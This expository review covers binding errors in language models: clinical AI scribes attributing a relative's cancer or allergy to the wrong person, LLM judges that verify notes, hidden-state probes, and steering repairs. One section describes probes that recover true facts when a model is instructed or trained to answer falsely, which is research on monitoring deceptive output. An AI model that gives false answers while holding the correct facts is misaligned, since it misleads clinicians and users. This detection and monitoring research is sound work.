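A rare error can still matter if its effects are serious. Doctors estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer partly from which relatives have had it, and a mother's cancer usually counts for more than a grandmother's because a mother is a closer relative. Listing the grandmother's cancer under the mother could lead to unnecessary screening or genetic tests, while the opposite mistake could delay screening for someone who needs it. In the census, 11 of the 18 findings about relatives received the most serious grade.

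Binding errors can also change treatment. If a scribe records a mother's penicillin allergy as her child's, doctors may avoid giving the child the best antibiotic for years. If it records the child's allergy as the mother's, it may also leave the warning out of the child's note.

Such errors can also spread, because clinicians often copy text from one note to the next. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 54% to 78% of the text in successive hospital notes was duplicated. Later readers rarely have reason to doubt a family history, since "breast cancer (mother)" looks just as plausible as "breast cancer (grandmother)". Neither the census nor the feedback study measured how many of these errors clinicians catch before signing.

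### Using a second model to check the note

One possible safeguard is an AI judge, a second model that compares the note with the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They put one error in each note, removing a fact from 293 notes and adding or altering one in 202 others. Each note also had a corrected version for comparison.

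The simplest judges answered yes or no to whether the transcript supported everything in the note. This is how often they flagged each kind of note:

| Judge | Fact added or altered | Fact removed | No planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT model | 84% | 10% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93% | 13% | 3% |

The GPT judge flagged notes with a missing fact about as often as correct notes. When it was also asked to look for omissions, it flagged 40% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the correct ones.

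A wrong relative is an altered fact, so it should be one of the errors that judges are good at finding. One judge's instructions included the example of an uncle's history attributed to the father. But the main scores combine errors about people with other errors, such as changed doses and reversed denials, so they do not measure how well the judges detect wrong relatives. A wrong dose may be easier to spot because the judge only has to compare two numbers, whereas to find a wrong relative it may have to work out who "she" is.

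Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. The researchers measured how often a judge scored a faulty text below its corrected version, where guessing would give 50%. Their best judge scored the faulty text lower for 94% of the notes with an added or altered fact, but for 83% of a separate set of clinical texts with errors labelled by physicians. The judge had no transcript for the second set, which probably explains part of the difference.

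The researchers found more omissions by changing the task. In one method, a model lists the facts in the transcript, and a judge checks whether each one is in the note. When the system flagged notes judged to lack a critical fact, it caught 25% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct ones.

That method could easily miss a wrong relative. In the note from Scribe C, one section contradicted the entry about the mother. If that section correctly named the grandmother, a judge looking for "the grandmother had breast cancer" would find it and stop looking. To catch the false entry, a judge has to start from "breast cancer (mother)" in the note and look for support in the transcript. The list-based system was worse at finding added and altered facts, scoring the faulty note below its corrected version only 66% of the time, compared with 79% to 94% for judges that read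 the whole note at once.

Neither method can catch a mistake that is already in the transcript. If the software has labelled the daughter's dizziness as the patient's, a note that repeats the error will match the transcript. Finding the error would require the original audio or someone who was in the room.

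## Detecting and repairing binding errors

When a model assigns a duty to the wrong party, the correct binding may still be present in its vectors without affecting the answer. Researchers might then be able to read it out and use it to correct the answer.

Ravulapalli and colleagues used their lists of eight entities and eight obligations to look for unused bindings. They followed each list with 64 random tokens and then the name of one entity, and the model had to give that entity's obligation. They trained a probe on a third of the trials, used another third to choose the layer it should read, and tested it on the rest.

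### Correct obligations behind wrong answers

Fourteen of the 16 models made enough mistakes to measure. When these models were wrong, the probe found the correct obligation 32.1% of the time on average, 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5% expected from guessing. The rate varied widely, from 8% in Pythia-410M and 14% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to 65% in OPT-1.3B.

The probe's 32.1% accuracy on wrong answers includes lucky guesses. A probe that read the binding in 22% of these answers and guessed among the eight obligations in the rest would get the same score. So for most wrong answers, the probe found no sign that the model still held the binding. The model may have held it in more cases than the probe detected, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complex form.

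The probe also passed the control that changes only the entity in the question, so it was not just detecting which obligations were listed or which came last. It averaged 49.6% accuracy and beat the 12.5% baseline in 15 of the 16 models.

In a separate experiment with four pairs and no random text, they again changed only the entity in the question. The probe gave the new entity's obligation 73% to 87% of the time and the old one's 10% to 13%. These controls show that the probe reads the binding in general but seem to include questions that the model answered correctly. Qwen2.5-14B, which was wrong only 2% of the time, scored 98% on the eight-pair control.

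Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found bindings that a model encoded but did not use in a different task. They assigned "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, put 256 tokens of filler after each, and asked the model for the first key's word. The filler repeated the wrong word 12 times. When Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong word, a probe on its last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy fell to 39%.

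Outsiders cannot run a probe on a closed commercial model, but they can ask it about each fact separately. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) did this with facts that a Claude model had learned in training. It asked the model to choose between two candidates, and separately asked about the fact that ruled out one candidate and the fact that fitted the other. In 61% of the cases where the model chose wrongly, it answered both questions about the facts correctly.

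### Flagging answers that disagree with the probe

Ravulapalli and colleagues also used the probe to flag likely errors. The probe's confidence alone is little help, because it can be confident of the correct obligation when the model gives a wrong one. They therefore made the score positive when the two agree and negative when they disagree:

score = +(probe's confidence) if the probe and the answer agree, −(probe's confidence) if they disagree

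If the model answers "insure" and the probe reads "repair" with a confidence of 0.9, the score is −0.9, which suggests an error.

They measured the detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows how much the signed score improved on three measures that use only the model's output:

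| Compared with | Gain in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence (the gap between its top two answers) | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

Predictive entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. It did about as well as the detector and needs no access to the model's internals. The probe, however, also suggests what the right answer might be.

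Other studies also found that internal signals add little to a good output-based detector. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the available output signals into one detector. Adding the model's internal states to it raised its AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found no consistent advantage for probes over confidence in six models that write code.

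### Pushing the answer towards the decoded binding

The researchers' repair uses the probe's reading to change the model's answer:

1. Before the test, average the vectors at the end of the question for each obligation.
2. On a new question, compare the model's answer with the probe's reading.
3. If they agree, change nothing.
4. If they disagree, push the vector away from the average for the model's answer and towards the average for the probe's reading, then run the remaining layers.

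In symbols, the new vector is:

h′ = h + 0.5 · ‖h‖ · (μ_probe − μ_answer) / ‖μ_probe − μ_answer‖

Here h is the original vector, ‖h‖ is its length, and each μ is the average vector for an obligation. The push is therefore half as long as the original vector. The method never uses the correct answer.

The test used lists of six pairs followed by 256 tokens of code-like text, so guessing would give 16.7%:

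| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 97% |
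| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% |

The repair raised accuracy by 16.8 percentage points on average, but the most accurate models gained very little. In 1,000 answers from Qwen2.5-14B, it would fix about 57 of the 110 wrong ones and make about 50 of the 890 correct ones wrong. Larger models may also make fewer of these errors to begin with. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that more complex stories no longer lowered accuracy in recent models with 70 billion parameters.

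Random pushes of the same length fixed only 2% to 18% of errors, so the direction of the push mattered. Aiming the push at the correct answer instead of the probe's reading fixed at least 88% of errors in six models, 54% in Qwen2.5-7B and 18% in DeepSeek-Coder. The probe's accuracy was therefore the main limit in those six models. In the other two, pushing at the chosen layer often failed to change the answer even with the right target.

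The layer and strength also need tuning for each model. With a fixed layer, the repair corrected at most 19% of errors in four other small models.

Anyone with an accurate probe could use its reading as the answer, so the push is more useful as evidence that some errors are failures of retrieval, not storage, than as a repair. The push doesn't change the list, which means that when it works, the correct binding must still have been readable at the end of the question.

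### Reminders in the prompt and overwritten duties

Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried adding the probe's reading to the prompt as a reminder before the question, instead of changing the vector. These reminders raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points across six models, while reminders that stated a wrong obligation lowered it by 9.6 points. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct was already 94% accurate, and the probe's reminders lowered its accuracy to 89%.

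The largest gain, DeepSeek-Coder's rise from 28% to 69%, is hard to explain because the probe had found the correct obligation in only 14% of that model's wrong answers on the main test. Reminders that inaccurate could not have produced so large an improvement. The researchers kept only summaries of these runs and base their causal claim on the push instead.

The probe did poorly when a later instruction overwrote a binding, as a contract amendment does. It found the correct obligation 31% of the time on Pythia-1.4B's wrong answers, close to the baseline for that test. It did no better when a binding applied only within a stated part of the text. Stating the overwriting rule in the prompt didn't help.

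A probe may fail to read an updated state because the model never stores it at the token being probed. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examined texts in which objects move between boxes. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B did not find the updated contents of all the boxes at the last token. However, Guo and colleagues could usually still read a variable's current value from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters after a wrong answer, so the problem does not affect every task with updates.

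### Why other repairs failed

In two other studies from 2026, a probe could detect a problem, but changing the model's internals corrected few or no errors. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as an overdose. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), while a probe on its vectors separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

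The 53-point gap that the researchers describe between what the model knows and what it does compares two different kinds of measure. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while 45% is the share of hazards flagged at one threshold. The 45% also came from a keyword search of the model's replies, and a better search raised it to 73%.

They tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards, one of them on Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its reasoning through named medical concepts:

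| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing named concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing 20 features learned from Qwen's vectors | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing Qwen's vectors at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Pushing Qwen's vectors at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing random concepts in Steerling-8B worked about as well as changing the relevant ones. Both kinds of change helped only at high strength. At a lower strength, they made the model miss as many previously detected hazards as they helped it newly detect.

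Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models of up to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. They pushed each model's vectors along the direction that separated its correct answers from its wrong ones, at six strengths, but this corrected none of the wrong answers. In the five largest models, the model's own confidence was a better indicator of errors than a probe, although the probe could flag errors before the answer began.

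The studies differ in several ways that could explain the results:

| | Ravulapalli and colleagues | Basu and colleagues | Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the correct answer | The prompt | The patient's case and medical knowledge | Facts learned in training |
| Target of the push | One obligation, chosen for each question | Hazard detection in general | Correct answers in general |
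| Form of the answer | One word | A free-text reply | A short answer |
| Errors fixed | 10% to 67% | 0% to 24% | None |

The target probably matters most for the trivia questions. A direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones does not indicate which city or person is correct, and a model that never learned the fact cannot retrieve it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that a probe could detect errors in models' reasoning, but that pushing against its error direction improved accuracy by at most 4%. A stronger push reduced accuracy by 6% in a model with 3 billion parameters.

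Missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for the clinical results, because the probe could identify which cases were hazardous. But each intervention used a single direction for hazards as different as overdoses and suicide risk, and it had to change a free-text reply instead of one word.

The best clinical repair fixed 24% of missed hazards in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, close to the 29% of errors that the binding repair fixed in the base version of that model. However, the binding repair spoiled 21% of correct answers, compared with 6% for the clinical repair. Nobody has run both methods on the same task, so it is unclear which differences matter.

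Pushing a model's vectors in a chosen direction can also change its answer without changing the binding. Dawlah and colleagues used a direction meant to make an entity the one who acts. In two of their three models, the push changed whom the model named but affected the underlying link between entity and role no more than control pushes did.

### Reading whole facts from a model's vectors

The probes above are used to answer one question at a time. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to recover every fact in a short text, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos), without asking the model anything. They tested Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, on texts that gave the country, job and favourite food of two people.

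The method uses separate probes to find names, countries, jobs and foods in the vectors, then attaches each country, job and food to the name whose vector has the most similar tag. To find the part of a vector that holds these tags, the researchers erased the difference between two people's tags, then looked for small changes to a name and an attribute that would link them again. They needed only 50 of the vector's 5,120 dimensions.

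Recovering the facts requires the tags as well as the right words. Using 50 random dimensions instead of the tags reduced the overlap between the recovered facts and the true ones from 99% to 33% on simple sentences. Overlap is the number of facts in both lists divided by the number in either.

They then compared the probes with asking the model directly, including after the instruction "Always answer the opposite." The table shows how often each method got all six facts right:

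| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 97% |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% |
| Stories in Spanish | 40% | 26% |
| Simple sentences, told to answer the opposite | 7% | 98% |
| Short stories, told to answer the opposite | 4% | 55% |
| Stories in Spanish, told to answer the opposite | 6% | 24% |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0% | 9% |

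The 9% in the last row understates how much the probes recovered, because the overlap with the true facts was still 68%. This suggests that a model can give false answers while still holding the correct bindings. But the researchers caused these false answers deliberately, so the results don't show how well the probes would catch an accidental mix-up between Vega and Ortiz.

A test of gender bias examined something closer to an accidental error. The texts stated the gender of each of two people, sometimes against the stereotype for their job. When the text went against the stereotype, both the model's answers and the probes were less accurate, but the probes' accuracy fell less. The researchers conclude that bias affects how the model forms bindings as well as how it answers. Reading the bindings would therefore not correct an error the model made while forming them.

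The method is still far from working on contracts. With three people, the measure of tag similarity did not clearly separate the second person from the third. Each probe was also limited to a fixed list of at most 60 values, whereas the duties in a contract can be almost anything.

### Remedies that change only the text

Users without access to a model's internals can still change what the model reads or check what it writes. One option is to list the parties and their duties in a table just before the question. The closest measured test comes from Karim and colleagues, who repeated the correct binding every 128 tokens in the filler before the question:

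| Model | Task | Filler length | Accuracy without reminders | Accuracy with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Two keys | 1,024 tokens | 0% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Two keys | 2,048 tokens | 0% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | First value of a changed key | 1,024 tokens | 44.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | First value of a changed key | 2,048 tokens | 0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Notes with multiple-choice questions | 2,048 tokens | 43.0% | 60.0% |
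| Gemma-2-9B-it | Notes with multiple-choice questions | 2,048 tokens | 82.0% | 100% |

The failure in the fourth row had a different cause, because the model had stopped giving any of the possible values as its answer.

The researchers wrote the reminders themselves, so these gains are a best case for a table that a model makes. *Moneyball with LLMs* (2025) found that models mixed up batsmen and bowlers when turning cricket reports with entangled roles into tables. Wrong reminders in the test by Ravulapalli and colleagues showed that a false entry can make later answers worse, so someone should check the table against the contract before relying on it.

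Another option is to replace pronouns and abbreviations with full names. *From Ambiguity to Accuracy* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to do this before searching documents and answering questions, and reports that both improved. But the model doing the rewriting has to work out whom each pronoun refers to, and models can be unreliable at this. In *Correct-Detect* (2025), Llama 3.1's accuracy on unambiguous pronouns ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the prompt. With some prompts, the model named famous people instead of anyone in the text.

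Reasoning before answering can help models with complicated sentences. Madhusudan and colleagues found that on the hardest questions about sentences with six nested clauses, reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 18% to 59% for plausible sentences and from 16% to 61% for implausible ones. But on moderately difficult questions about implausible sentences with one nested clause, accuracy fell from 95% to 83%.

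The measured benefit of reasoning also depends on the baseline. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 29 open models reasoned in writing about a third of the time even when told not to. The most accurate of these models gained 2.7 points from reasoning when the baseline was simply asking it to answer directly, but 16 points when the researchers started each answer for it and cut it off after a few words. A small measured gain may therefore mean only that the model was already reasoning in the baseline answers.

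A second pass can also check each attribution against the text. Karim and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct list its claims and cite the passage supporting each one. A verifier then estimated how likely each claim was to be true with and without the cited passage, and flagged the answer if the passage added too little support.

With 2,048 tokens of filler, 69% of answers passed the check. Of these, 99.5% were correct, compared with 64% of the flagged answers. In 1,000 answers, the check would flag about 314, of which about 200 would be correct. The check, like the gate that makes an agent ask before acting, catches errors but also causes many unnecessary interruptions.

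The check was less reliable on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions. Only 21% of the answers passed, and 83% of those were correct, compared with 62% of the flagged answers.
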